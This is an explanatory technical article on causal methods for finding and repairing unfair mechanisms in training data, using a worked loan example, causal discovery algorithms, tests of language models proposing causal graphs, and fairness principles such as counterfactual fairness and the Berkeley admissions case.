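# Finding and repairing unfair causal mechanisms to produce fair data

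## What the method does and the causal ideas it uses

Banks, universities and employers keep records of past decisions, and developers use them to train models that make new decisions. If loan officers refused black applicants whom they would have accepted had they been white, a model that predicts the officers' decisions well will predict those refusals too. Causal repair of training data is an attempt to correct the records before developers train models on them.

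The method has two stages. In the first, an analyst identifies the routes by which a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex, on which unequal treatment is unlawful or widely held to be wrong) has affected the outcome, which is the decision or result that a model will learn to predict. The analyst judges some of those routes unfair and, in the second stage, replaces the mechanisms behind them. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable arises from its direct causes and chance, such as a bank's lending policy or the process that sorts people into neighbourhoods. The new mechanisms, together with the old ones left in place, produce data that satisfy a stated fairness principle, for instance that race may influence lending only through income.

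### A loan example

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) introduces the problem with an example that has four variables: race, postcode, income and loan. Race influences where applicants live and what they earn, and the bank's decision depends on race, postcode and income.

Half the applicants belong to an advantaged group, $c^+$, and half to a disadvantaged one, $c^-$. A good postcode has probability 0.8 in $c^+$ and 0.4 in $c^-$. High income has probability 0.6 in $c^+$ and 0.4 in $c^-$, and within each group postcode and income are independent. The bank approves an applicant with probability 0.2, plus 0.1 for belonging to $c^+$, plus 0.2 for a good postcode, plus 0.4 for a high income. The approval rates follow:

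$$c^+:\; 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2(0.8) + 0.4(0.6) = 0.70 \qquad c^-:\; 0.2 + 0.2(0.4) + 0.4(0.4) = 0.44$$

The bank approves 70% of one group and 44% of the other. How much of this 26-point gap is unfair depends on how much of it comes through each causal path from race to loan approval, and on which of those paths we consider justified.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

In the example, dropping the race column and training on the rest removes about eight of the 26 points. A model that learns approval rates from postcode and income alone predicts, on average, 66% for $c^+$ and 48% for $c^-$. The two groups still differ in postcode and income, and both still raise the model's predictions. The predictions also retain part of the bank's open preference for $c^+$, because an applicant with a good postcode and a high income belongs to $c^+$ with probability 75%, and one with neither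 does so with probability 18%. The prediction for the first kind of applicant therefore includes part of the bonus that the bank gave only to $c^+$. Deleting postcode and income too would close the gap, but the model would then predict 57% for every applicant.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how well the other columns predict the protected attribute in datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. They trained a classifier to make this prediction and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, an income dataset, and 0.98 for race in a dataset on violent crime rates, but only 0.69 for race in Compas, a reoffending dataset.

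They then deliberately corrupted the training labels. In the Adult dataset, they relabelled every high-earning woman as a low earner and fitted a logistic regression to the non-protected columns. On unaltered test data, the model had been 8 percentage points better at recognising high earners among men than among women, and the relabelling widened that gap to 55 points. Relabelling black defendants in the Compas dataset in the same way left the gap almost unchanged, at 15 points, compared with 17 before. Deleting the protected columns therefore gives some protection when the remaining columns carry little information about group membership, but an analyst can't assume that this is the case.

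Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders currently leave out protected attributes, look for features such as ZIP codes, surnames or occupations that carry the same information, and typically drop those too, which lowers predictive performance. Correlation alone is a poor guide to which features to drop. Income, for example, correlates with race, but most people would still want a lender to consider it.

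### From finding discrimination to removing it

Computer scientists approached discrimination as a search problem. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) looked for discriminatory rules in databases of decisions. They showed that removing all discriminatory attributes does not prevent discrimination when someone can bring in outside knowledge.

The extended version of that work, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini's *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, gives a hypothetical case from New York. The records don't include race, but 95% of applicants from ZIP code 10451 are in the bad credit class, against 25% in the city as a whole, and census data show that 80% of the people there are black. Even if all of the well-rated 5% were black, 75 of every 80 black residents, or 94%, would have a bad rating, which is about 3.7 times the city's rate. This is redlining,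 the refusal of credit by neighbourhood. The arithmetic proves that black residents bear a disproportionate burden, but it doesn't separate race from other differences between 10451 and the rest of New York.

The same group also tried to correct discrimination. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) adjusted the confidence of discriminatory rules inside rule-based classifiers. But discovery and prevention remained mostly separate lines of work, and Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo (2016) covered them in separate parts of their conference tutorial, *Algorithmic Bias*.

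Three months later, Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu at the University of Arkansas began publishing their causal papers. They objected that the standard measures count the whole difference between two groups as discrimination, including the part that a legitimate factor explains. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) dealt with direct discrimination, where the decision depends on the protected attribute itself. The framework paper with the loan graph added indirect discrimination, which passes through an apparently neutral attribute such as postcode. By 2019, *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* had extended the approach to cases where the data can only bound an indirect effect. The same causal model is used to discover discrimination and to remove it. The analyst measures the unfair effect on the model, alters the model until the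 effect is small enough, and draws new data from the altered version.

### The causal model

Causal modelling is much older than its use in fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces it to the statistics of the 1920s, and above all to the biologist Sewall Wright. The version that fairness researchers use, the structural causal model, owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three parts:

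- $V$, the recorded variables (here race, postcode, income and loan);
- $U$, background variables that nobody recorded and that stand for everything else, including chance;
- $F$, one equation for each recorded variable, $x_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, which computes its value from its direct causes $pa_i$, called its parents, and its own background term.

The causal graph is a diagram of this model, with an arrow from each parent to each of its children and no loops. In the loan example, arrows run from race to postcode, income and loan, and from postcode and income to loan.

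Zhang and colleagues assume that the background terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes, meaning unrecorded variables that influence two recorded ones. Each variable is then independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known, and the probability of a complete record splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(v) = \prod_{x \in v} P(x \mid pa_x)$$

With $c$ for race, $z$ for postcode, $i$ for income and $y$ for the loan, the example becomes $P(c)\,P(z \mid c)\,P(i \mid c)\,P(y \mid c, z, i)$. Each factor is a conditional probability table that describes one mechanism. The share of all applicants who belong to $c^-$, have a poor postcode and a high income, and get the loan is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$, or 7.2%.

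### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on a good postcode selects the applicants who have one, whereas intervening gives every applicant a good postcode, whatever their race, and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes an intervention as $do(\cdot)$. The distribution after an intervention is the same product of conditional probabilities, but without the factor for the altered variable and with that variable set to its new value in the remaining factors.

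The two operations give different results in the example. The approval rate is 68% among applicants with a good postcode and 40.5% among those with a poor one, a difference of 27.5 points. If everyone had a good postcode, the rate would be 65%, and if everyone had a poor one, it would be 45%. This difference is 20 points, which is the weight the bank puts on postcode. The other 7.5 points come from race, which affects both postcode and approval.

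For race itself, the two operations give the same result because no arrow in the graph points into it. The whole 26-point gap is therefore the total causal effect of race in this model. The results can differ if race and approval have a common cause, or if the selection of records depends on both.

### Counterfactuals

An intervention describes a population, while a counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for a particular individual if another variable had been different. Computing a counterfactual requires the equations as well as the probability tables. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) describe Pearl's three steps in their survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*. Abduction infers the individual's background terms from what happened, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction runs the equations again with the same background terms.

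Suppose each background term in the loan example is a random number between 0 and 1, and a good postcode, a high income or an approval occurs when its number falls below the relevant probability. The bank has refused a woman from $c^-$ with a poor postcode and a low income. Would it have approved her had she belonged to $c^+$?

Her postcode and income numbers must both lie above 0.4, and her approval number above 0.2, or her record would look different. Now move her to $c^+$, where the cut-offs for postcode and income are 0.8 and 0.6. She would have had a good postcode with probability $(0.8-0.4)/0.6 = 2/3$ and a high income with probability $1/3$. Her chance of approval comes to

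$$\frac{0.1 + 0.2\,(2/3) + 0.4\,(1/3)}{0.8} \approx 0.46$$

The 46% depends on an assumption that no data can check. If each person instead had separate, unrelated random numbers for the life in $c^-$ and the life in $c^+$, every table and the result of every intervention would stay the same. But her record would be unrelated to how she would have fared in the other group, and her chance of approval would rise to 70%. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that structural equations can give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals. They add that statements about fairness to an individual, as opposed to averages over a group, need these untestable assumptions.

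### Which variables to hold fixed

An analyst who wants to isolate one route from race to loan has to shut off the others, usually by comparing people who are alike in certain respects. A graphical test called d-separation tells which respects will do. A set of variables $Z$ blocks a path between two variables if either of these holds:

- the path contains a chain $a \rightarrow m \rightarrow b$ or a fork $a \leftarrow m \rightarrow b$ whose middle variable $m$ is in $Z$;
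- the path contains a collider $a \rightarrow m \leftarrow b$, and neither $m$ nor any descendant of $m$ is in $Z$.

If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent among people with the same values of $Z$.

The collider condition is easy to miss. Postcode and income both affect the loan decision, so comparing only people with the same decision creates an association between postcode and income. Within $c^+$, 60% of applicants have a high income whatever their postcode. Among the *approved* members of $c^+$, the figure is 73% for those with a good postcode and 78% for those with a poor one, because applicants with a poor postcode more often needed a high income to be approved. The same selection occurs when a bank keeps records only of the loans it granted.

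*Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* uses an invented university to show how conditioning on the wrong variable misleads. Women there apply more often to computer science, which admits fewer people, and men to electrical engineering. Among applicants with equal test scores, women's admission rate is ten percentage points lower than men's (25% against 35% at low scores, 55% against 65% at high ones). Among applicants to the same subject, the gap is zero, because conditioning on subject blocks the path from gender through subject to admission, which conditioning on test score leaves open.

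In a second set of figures, the university admits 43% of each sex, and the rates also match within each subject. But they differ when applicants are split by both subject and score. In computer science, 30% of women with low scores are admitted compared with 36% of men, while 50% of women with high scores are admitted compared with 40% of men. Equal overall rates can therefore hide unequal treatment in opposite directions. To test for direct discrimination, Zhang and colleagues derive a rule that compares people who have the same values for every parent of the decision except the protected attribute. If no gap appears in any of those subgroups, none can appear under any other valid comparison.

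### Changing one factor and keeping the rest

The factorisation also makes repair possible. If we replace one table in the product for the loan example with another whose rows add up to one, the result is still a probability distribution. We can check this by summing over the loan first. The loan probabilities total one for every combination of race, postcode and income, so they drop out. Income and postcode then drop out in the same way, followed by race. The same argument works whatever probabilities the tables contain.

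Changing one table affects only that variable and those downstream of it. If the probability of high income in $c^-$ rose to 50%, the approval rate there would rise from 44% to 48%, with postcodes and the bank's rule unchanged. Changing the lending table would affect only approvals. To produce a new dataset, the analyst draws a race for each record, then a postcode and an income given that race, and then a decision from the new lending table.

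The calculation works on any graph without loops, but the new records will resemble those a fairer bank would have produced only if each mechanism stays the same when another changes. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of causal frameworks, describes this invariance as an emphasis of structural models. The assumption is plausible for a single round of loan decisions but much less so over decades, because a bank that lends evenly will eventually change who can afford to live where. The tables also depend on the graph. If postcode affects income through the jobs within reach, the income table needs a column for postcode, and any change to the postcode mechanism will also change incomes.

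## Obtaining a causal graph of the data

In the loan example, the arrows were given, but an analyst working with a real bank's records has to find them first. A randomised experiment would be the most reliable way, but nobody can assign race or sex at random. Analysts therefore draw the graph from expert knowledge, run an algorithm that searches for graphs consistent with the data, or ask a language model.

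Experts know things that no statistical test would reveal. A loan officer, for example, knows which fields the bank's scoring system uses, and so which arrows can point to the decision. But the same officer may know little about how race affects income, and another expert may draw a different graph. The work also grows quickly, since a table with 15 columns has 105 pairs of variables to consider. Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Discovery for Fairness* that earlier papers on causal fairness either assumed that the graph was known or ran a single search algorithm, PC. Zhang and colleagues built their graphs with PC and assumed that the result was correct.

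### The PC algorithm

PC is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who devised it. If no arrow connects two variables, they are independent given some set of other variables, and PC looks for such sets. With unlimited data from the loan example, it would proceed as follows.

1. Link every pair of variables. Race, postcode, income and loan give six links, none of them with a direction yet.
2. Test each pair for independence, and delete the link if the test finds it. Here all six pairs are associated. Even postcode and income go together, because race influences both: 53% of applicants with a good postcode have a high income, against 45% of those with a poor one.
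3. Repeat the tests among people who share the value of one other variable. Within each racial group postcode and income are independent, so PC deletes their link and notes that race separated them.
4. Repeat with two variables held fixed, then three, for as long as any variable has enough neighbours. Nothing more disappears, and five links remain.
5. Find the colliders. Postcode and income both have a link to the loan but not to each other, and PC separated them without holding the loan fixed. If the loan were their common cause, or a step between them, that would have been impossible. Both arrows must therefore point at the loan.
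6. Direct any other link that has only one possible direction. An arrow from loan to race would create a loop unless postcode and income both pointed at race. Race would then be a collider, which step 3 has ruled out, so the arrow runs from race to loan.

PC stops there, with the links from race to postcode and from race to income still undirected.

Any of the tests can go wrong on real data. The analyst sets a significance threshold, and PC deletes a link whenever the evidence of association falls short of it, so PC may miss a weak but real influence when the dataset is small. A wrongly deleted link can also cause step 5 to point nearby arrows the wrong way.

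### Equivalent graphs and time order

Three graphs fit the PC algorithm's output. In the first, race influences both postcode and income. In the second, postcode influences race, which influences income. In the third, income influences race, which influences postcode. These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences. They can produce exactly the same data, so more records would not show which one is correct.

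The choice between them still changes the result. If postcode influenced race, the difference in postcodes would no longer be an effect of race, and race's total effect on lending would fall from 26 points to 18.

Analysts can use time order to direct links in the graph by sorting the variables into tiers and forbidding arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. People have their race before they have a postcode or an income, so if the only undirected links are between race and these two variables, both arrows must start at race, and the graph is complete. In employment data, sex and age go into the first tier, education into the second, and job and pay into the third. Tiers can't direct a link between two variables in the same tier, such as education and marital status.

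### Score-based search and LiNGAM

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) compares whole graphs instead of testing pairs of variables. It gives each graph a score, the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = \ln \hat{L} - \frac{k}{2}\ln N$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting tables for that graph, $k$ is the number of probabilities in those tables, and $N$ is the number of records. GES starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most, until no addition raises it. It then removes links by the same rule. Suppose it has already linked race to income and considers an arrow from postcode to income. The arrow would add two probabilities to the income table, so with 10,000 records it would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. Since postcode has no influence on income, that would happen only by chance,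 in about one dataset in 10,000. Tetrad, a free software package, includes a faster version called FGES. Both return a class of equivalent graphs, as PC does.

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can determine the direction of every arrow, but only for continuous variables with linear effects and background terms that don't follow a normal distribution. If $x$ causes $y$ in such a model, the errors from predicting $y$ with $x$ are independent of $x$, while the errors from predicting $x$ with $y$ depend on $y$. LiNGAM uses this asymmetry to find a variable that no other variable in the data influences, subtracts its effect from the others and repeats until all the variables are in causal order.

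In a shorter version of the 2022 paper, also titled *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) simulated 100,000 records from a linear model with six variables and seven arrows. PC and GES found all seven links but could determine the direction of only four. LiNGAM recovered the whole graph when the background terms were uniformly distributed but got it wrong when they were normally distributed. They couldn't use LiNGAM on Compas or Adult because those datasets contain both numerical and categorical variables.

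### How lending and policing data break the assumptions

All these algorithms assume that the causal graph has no cycles. PC, GES and LiNGAM also assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the selection of records does not depend on the variables. PC and GES also assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel.

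Hidden common causes are likely in both lending and criminal justice. Family wealth helps people to live in good neighbourhoods and to offer collateral, so if a loan dataset doesn't record it, postcode will appear to influence lending more than it does. Heavy patrols in a district raise both the number of past arrests among its residents and their chance of another arrest, so past arrests may appear to cause reoffending. FCI, an extension of PC, allows for hidden common causes. It draws a double-headed arrow where it detects one and marks the ends of links that it can't determine, so its graphs are often less definite than PC's.

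The second university example from *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* violates faithfulness because opposite biases at low and high scores cancel out. PC would find no association between sex and admission in its first round of tests, so it would delete the link between them. An employer or bank that offsets one bias with another could escape detection in the same way.

Loops arise when decisions affect later decisions. Someone refused a bank loan may earn less as a result and look like a worse risk next time. Police who patrol where they made arrests will make more arrests there. A graph without loops can represent this if the records are dated. For example, income in 2024 can influence a loan in 2025, which influences income in 2026. If the table has a single undated income column, the graph can't separate income before the loan from income after it.

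Selection is hard to avoid, because banks observe repayment only for the loans they granted, and police files cover only people officers stopped or arrested. A search algorithm will add links to the graph to account for the associations that selection creates, such as one between postcode and income among approved applicants.

### Language models as a source of arrows

A language model can propose a causal graph from only the names and descriptions of the variables. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on six published graphs, asking for each ordered pair of variables whether the first directly causes the second. The models often detected a connection between two variables but got its type or direction wrong. They predicted a direct influence for 40.0% of the pairs that had only an indirect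 one and for 36.0% of the pairs whose arrow ran the other way, compared with 28.2% of all other pairs without an arrow. In more than 80% of the errors on indirect and reversed pairs, the model's stated confidence was at least 80%. Mistaking indirect influences for direct ones matters a great deal for fairness, because it can make an effect of race that passes through income look like direct discrimination.

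Models of 31 to 72 billion parameters did better than smaller ones on five of the six graphs but not on the largest, which has 186 variables. *NoisyCausal* (2026) reports much better results for GPT-4, which scored above 85 out of 100 for finding the right arrows but only had to extract a graph from a written description.

*Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) compared search algorithms with language models on simulated data whose true graph was known. The records resembled the Adult dataset and were generated from a graph with 15 variables and 28 arrows, including direct arrows from sex and race to income, with added noise and a hidden common cause. PC and GES missed both direct arrows. A language model asked about every pair of variables found both, but it produced 69 arrows in total, including a false one from age to income. Zanna and Sano's own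 method uses statistical association to help choose which pairs to ask about. It found the two direct arrows without the false one, but recovered fewer than half of the 28. Zanna and Sano chose its settings by comparing its output with the true graph, which an analyst with real records can't do.

A causal graph can be mostly correct but lack an arrow that a fairness analysis needs. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) had a language model reconstruct an 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease in which sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. They ran three prompting methods five times each, and 12 of the 15 graphs led to a different conclusion about the effect of sex than the reference graph did. The method that was most accurate overall led to the wrong conclusion in all five runs.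 In four of those runs, its graph had no arrows to or from sex, so the estimated effect was zero. The model had proposed arrows from sex in every run, but in three of them it deleted the last of these when told to remove weakly justified arrows.

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small one from July 2024, and current models may make fewer such mistakes. An analyst should still check each possible arrow from the protected attribute, whatever method produced the graph, because an arrow omitted by mistake looks the same as an absence of discrimination.

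### Different graphs, different verdicts

Binkytė and colleagues measured how much the estimated effect of race or sex depends on the choice of graph. They ran PC, FCI and GES on real datasets common in fairness research, directed the undecided links in every permissible way and estimated the effect under each resulting graph. They separated out the part of the effect that passes through proxy attributes, which are intermediate variables whose use they judged to pass on discrimination. The table gives the ranges in percentage points, where positive numbers indicate a disadvantage to non-white people or women. The German credit figures come from Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues.

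| Dataset | Effect | Range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Compas, 5,915 defendants | Race on reoffending, total | 5.0 to 12.5 |
| Compas | Race on reoffending, through age and sex | −6.4 to 9.6 |
| Adult, 32,561 people | Sex on income, through age and marital status | −0.3 to 18.4 |
| German credit, 1,000 borrowers | Sex on default, total | 0 to 7.4 |

PC and FCI also produced a direct arrow from race to reoffending in Compas, while GES did not. An auditor who regards any direct effect as discrimination would reach opposite conclusions depending on the algorithm. But in a Dutch census dataset, all the graphs gave a total disadvantage to women of around 30 points, even though PC and FCI allowed 17 causal paths from sex to occupation and GES only four.

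In Compas, the estimated effect through age and sex changes sign depending on whether the graph has race influencing age or age influencing race. Time order doesn't settle the direction, because race, sex and age are all in the first tier. Neither direction makes much sense, since age doesn't change a person's race and race doesn't determine their sex. The associations more likely reflect who was arrested in Broward County, Florida, where the data come from. An analyst who accepts this would compare defendants of the same age and sex. FCI's graph implies the same comparison, which gives the lowest total effect, 5.0 points.

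People can also disagree about a graph. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) simulated two loan officers whose graphs of the German credit data differ only in whether they include an arrow from gender to credit risk. Álvarez trained a model for each officer on 700 records and applied both models to the same 300 applicants. Each officer approves applicants whose predicted chance of being a good risk is at least 70%. The officer whose graph has the arrow approves 24% of women and 83% of men, while the other approves 44% of women and 61% of men. They disagree about 65 of the 300 applicants, yet their predictions are almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.563 and 0.555.

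Those accuracies are barely better than guessing, so they are a weak test of either graph. The cut-off also exaggerates the disagreement. When Álvarez set every applicant's gender to female and then to male, the two models' predicted probabilities differed by only about four points on average, but they clustered so closely around 70% that small shifts changed many decisions.

Álvarez argues that such graphs express worldviews, and that a finding of bias holds only relative to one worldview. That may be true of which paths count as unfair, but whether an arrow exists is partly a question of fact. The disputed arrow's estimated weight was 0.383, and two standard errors below that is 0.003, so 700 records could hardly settle whether it belongs in the graph. The officers could settle it if they had many more records and agreed on the other arrows.

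If the graph is still uncertain, an analyst can repeat the analysis with every plausible graph and report the range of results. Some repair methods avoid this problem by requiring only a list of admissible attributes, the intermediate variables whose influence on the outcome is legitimate. The DECAF paper tests its synthetic data generator with deliberately wrong graphs.

### Sensitivity analysis for hidden common causes

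An analyst can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong the influence of an unrecorded variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion, even though that influence can't be tested. The analyst assumes a hidden common cause of a certain strength, recalculates the result, and repeats this with greater strengths until the conclusion changes.

Suppose a bank sets credit limits partly by income. Let $c$ be 1 for members of the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and let income $i$ and credit limit $l$ follow

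$$i = a\,c + u_i, \qquad l = b\,c + w\,i + u_l$$

The direct effect of group membership on the limit is $b$. We measure income and limits in units that give both background terms a standard deviation of 1, and call the correlation between these terms $p$. An ordinary regression of limit on group and income assumes that $p$ is zero. If it isn't, the regression returns $b - ap$ instead of $b$.

If $a$ is 0.5 and the regression gives a direct effect of 0.2, the true direct effect is $0.2 + 0.5p$. If unrecorded family wealth raises both incomes and credit limits, $p$ is positive and the regression underestimates the discrimination. At $p = 0.4$, the true direct effect is 0.4, twice the estimate. For the true direct effect to be zero, $p$ would have to be −0.4, which requires something that raises people's incomes while lowering their credit limits. People who know the bank can judge whether such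 a thing exists. The estimate of the total effect of group membership, $b + aw$, is correct for any $p$, so in this model the hidden cause affects only how the total is divided between the direct and indirect paths.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, extended the idea to non-linear models and to counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to give each person the same prediction they would have received as a member of another group. One of their examples was law school admission, where race influences earlier grades and admission test scores, and grades influence scores. They first fitted this graph, assuming that the background terms (the parts of each student's record that race does not explain) are independent. They then trained a model to predict first-year grades from these terms alone.

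To test the model, Kilbertus and colleagues refit the graph with correlated background terms, compute what each student's record would have been under another race and measure how much the prediction changes. They search all correlations up to a chosen limit for the worst case. With more than two variables there are too many combinations to try one by one, so they use numerical optimisation. An analyst can also choose a level of unfairness that would be unacceptable, find the weakest correlation that could produce it and ask experts whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible.

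Predictors built to be counterfactually fair became less fair as the hidden correlation grew. Even when it was high, their fairness deteriorated less than that of ordinary predictors trained on all the features or on all except the protected attribute. Correcting for race with an imperfect graph therefore no longer guaranteed fairness, but it still had an advantage over deleting the race column. The method assumes that the graph's arrows are correct, so it does not protect against reversed or missing arrows.

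More recent work on causal effects in general reports an interval instead of a worst case. In the methods that *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes, a parameter $\Gamma$ limits how strongly the hidden cause may be related to the treatment among people with the same recorded characteristics. The interval is a single number if the analyst allows no hidden cause, and widens as $\Gamma$ allows a stronger one. To apply these methods to discrimination, the analyst would replace the treatment with group membership. A finding of discrimination would then hold until $\Gamma$ is large enough for the interval to include zero.

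## Deciding which causal influences are unfair

An analyst can use the causal graph to divide the 26-point gap in the loan example among its routes. The bank's preference for $c^+$ accounts for 10 points. Postcode accounts for 8, because members of $c^+$ are 40 points more likely to have a good one and a good one adds 20 points to the chance of approval. Income accounts for the other 8, because the groups differ by 20 points in income and income has a weight of 40 points. The graph shows that these influences exist, but somebody still has to judge which of them are unfair.

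Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) introduced labels for these judgements in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. An intermediate variable is an admissible attribute (they call it "resolving") if we accept the protected attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory. It is a proxy attribute if we think it should not affect the prediction. Both are descendants of the protected attribute, so they look alike in the graph.

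The labels aren't enough without the graph either. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two graphs that can produce identical data. In one, the protected attribute influences the most accurate prediction only through an admissible attribute, while in the other it also does so through another path. An analyst could not determine which case applies from any statistic computed from the data.

Unlabelled variables need a default rule. A sceptic counts every path from the protected attribute as unfair unless an admissible attribute lies on it, whereas a benevolent analyst accepts every path unless a proxy lies on it. The sceptic is the more lenient of the two when a path contains both an admissible attribute and a proxy. For example, if postcode affects income through the jobs within reach, one path runs from race through postcode and income to the loan. The sceptic accepts this path because income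 is admissible, but the benevolent analyst rejects it because postcode is a proxy. Zhang and colleagues would also reject it, since they count every path through a proxy as indirect discrimination.

### Six principles applied to the loan example

**No direct effect** requires that applicants with the same postcode and income have the same chance of a loan, whatever their race. The bank would have to drop its 10-point bonus for $c^+$ or give it to everyone, which would still leave a gap of 16 points.

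**No effect through proxy attributes.** If postcode is a proxy, its 8 points must go. For Zhang and colleagues, this means that race must not influence lending through postcode. The bank could keep its 20-point weight on postcode if good postcodes were equally common in both groups. Kilbertus and colleagues require more, namely that changing the proxy leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

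$$P(\hat{y} \mid do(z)) = P(\hat{y} \mid do(z')) \quad \text{for all postcodes } z, z'$$

Under their definition, postcode may have no overall influence, even between two applicants of the same race.

**Conditional fairness.** Among people with the same admissible attributes $r$, the decision must not depend on the protected attribute:

$$P(\hat{y} \mid c^+, r) = P(\hat{y} \mid c^-, r)$$

The bank now approves 86% of high earners in $c^+$ and 68% of those in $c^-$. For low earners, the rates are 46% and 28%. If income is the only admissible attribute, the repair has to close both 18-point gaps, which leaves the 8-point difference that comes through income. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) uses a causal version of this comparison, which sets the admissible attributes to $r$ instead of selecting people who have those values. The two versions agree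 in the loan graph, but they can differ if a hidden cause influences both income and lending.

**Demographic parity** requires both groups to have the same rate of positive decisions. An analyst can check this from the two approval rates, without a graph or a list of admissible attributes. But it doesn't constrain who gets the loans within each group, so a bank could satisfy it while choosing carefully in $c^+$ and at random in $c^-$.

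**Counterfactual fairness.** Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that each person's prediction stay the same had they belonged to another group. Write $\hat{y}_{c^+}$ and $\hat{y}_{c^-}$ for the predictions that a person from group $c$ with other recorded values $x$ would receive as a member of each group. The two must have the same distribution:

$$P(\hat{y}_{c^+} \mid x, c) = P(\hat{y}_{c^-} \mid x, c)$$

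A predictor meets this condition if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence. Postcode and income both fail that test, but the bank could use the random numbers behind them. Suppose it scores everyone as a member of $c^+$: 0.3, plus 0.2 if the postcode number is below 0.8, plus 0.4 if the income number is below 0.6. An applicant from $c^+$ with a poor postcode and a low income scores 30%. The refused woman from $c^-$ had the same record. As a member of $c^+$ she would have had a good postcode with probability 2/3 and a high income with probability 1/3, as calculated earlier, so her expected score is 57%. (Her chance of approval came to only 46% because it also took account of the bank's refusal.)

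Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show why such a predictor may need the protected attribute. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge members of that race. Including race in a linear regression separates the two reasons for owning a red car and makes the prices counterfactually fair.

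**The fictitious and normatively desired world.** In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) imagine a world in which protected attributes have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. Counterfactual fairness changes a person's group, but their approach changes the mechanisms instead. To approximate this world, they give, for example, a non-white person at the 5th percentile of their own group the value at the 5th percentile of the white group. If the bank's records went through the same process, with $c^+$ as the reference group, both groups would have an approval rate of 70%. Bothmann and colleagues also want each person's probability in the imagined world to be predicted accurately, so equal rates would not be enough.

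The table shows what each principle does to the gap if the bank changes nothing else.

| Principle | Points removed | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | 10 | 16 |
| No effect through postcode | 8 | 18 |
| Both of these | 18 | 8 |
| Conditional fairness given income | 18 | 8 |
| Demographic parity | 26 | 0 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 26 | 0 |
| Fictitious and normatively desired world | 26 | 0 |

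### The dispute over admissible attributes

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. Within each department the rates were roughly equal, but more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Admissions therefore come close to conditional fairness if department choice is admissible, but the gap of almost 10 points counts as unfair if it isn't. The gap also violates counterfactual fairness, because *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in this example, without hidden common causes, a counterfactually fair process would admit men and women at equal rates.

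The argument for treating department choice as a fair influence is that applicants make the choice themselves and those who decide on admissions don't control it. Loftus and colleagues call this a judgement call, though one that many analysts would accept. They also quote the opposing view from Bickel and colleagues, who analysed the Berkeley figures in 1975 and thought that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" into crowded and poorly funded fields. On that view, the choice of department carries an earlier injustice into the admission figures.

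Both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. An investigator who wants to know whether Berkeley's departments treated women worse than men has to compare applicants to the same department. But someone repairing the records to train a new admissions model has to consider that learning from department choice will make the model keep admitting a smaller share of women than of men, as long as women's choices of department stay the same.

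Whether an influence is unfair can also depend on the purpose of the decision. Plečko and Meinshausen would allow physical strength to influence hiring for a physical job, but not a college's selection of students for athletics training, where they would not want men to have an advantage. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) supports the employer by arguing that a method that removes the whole difference between the sexes may reject a man in favour of a much weaker woman. This argument justifies selecting only for the strength the job needs. If a warehouse tests whether applicants can lift 50 kg but nobody there lifts more than 20 kg, part of the test's effect on women is unjustified.

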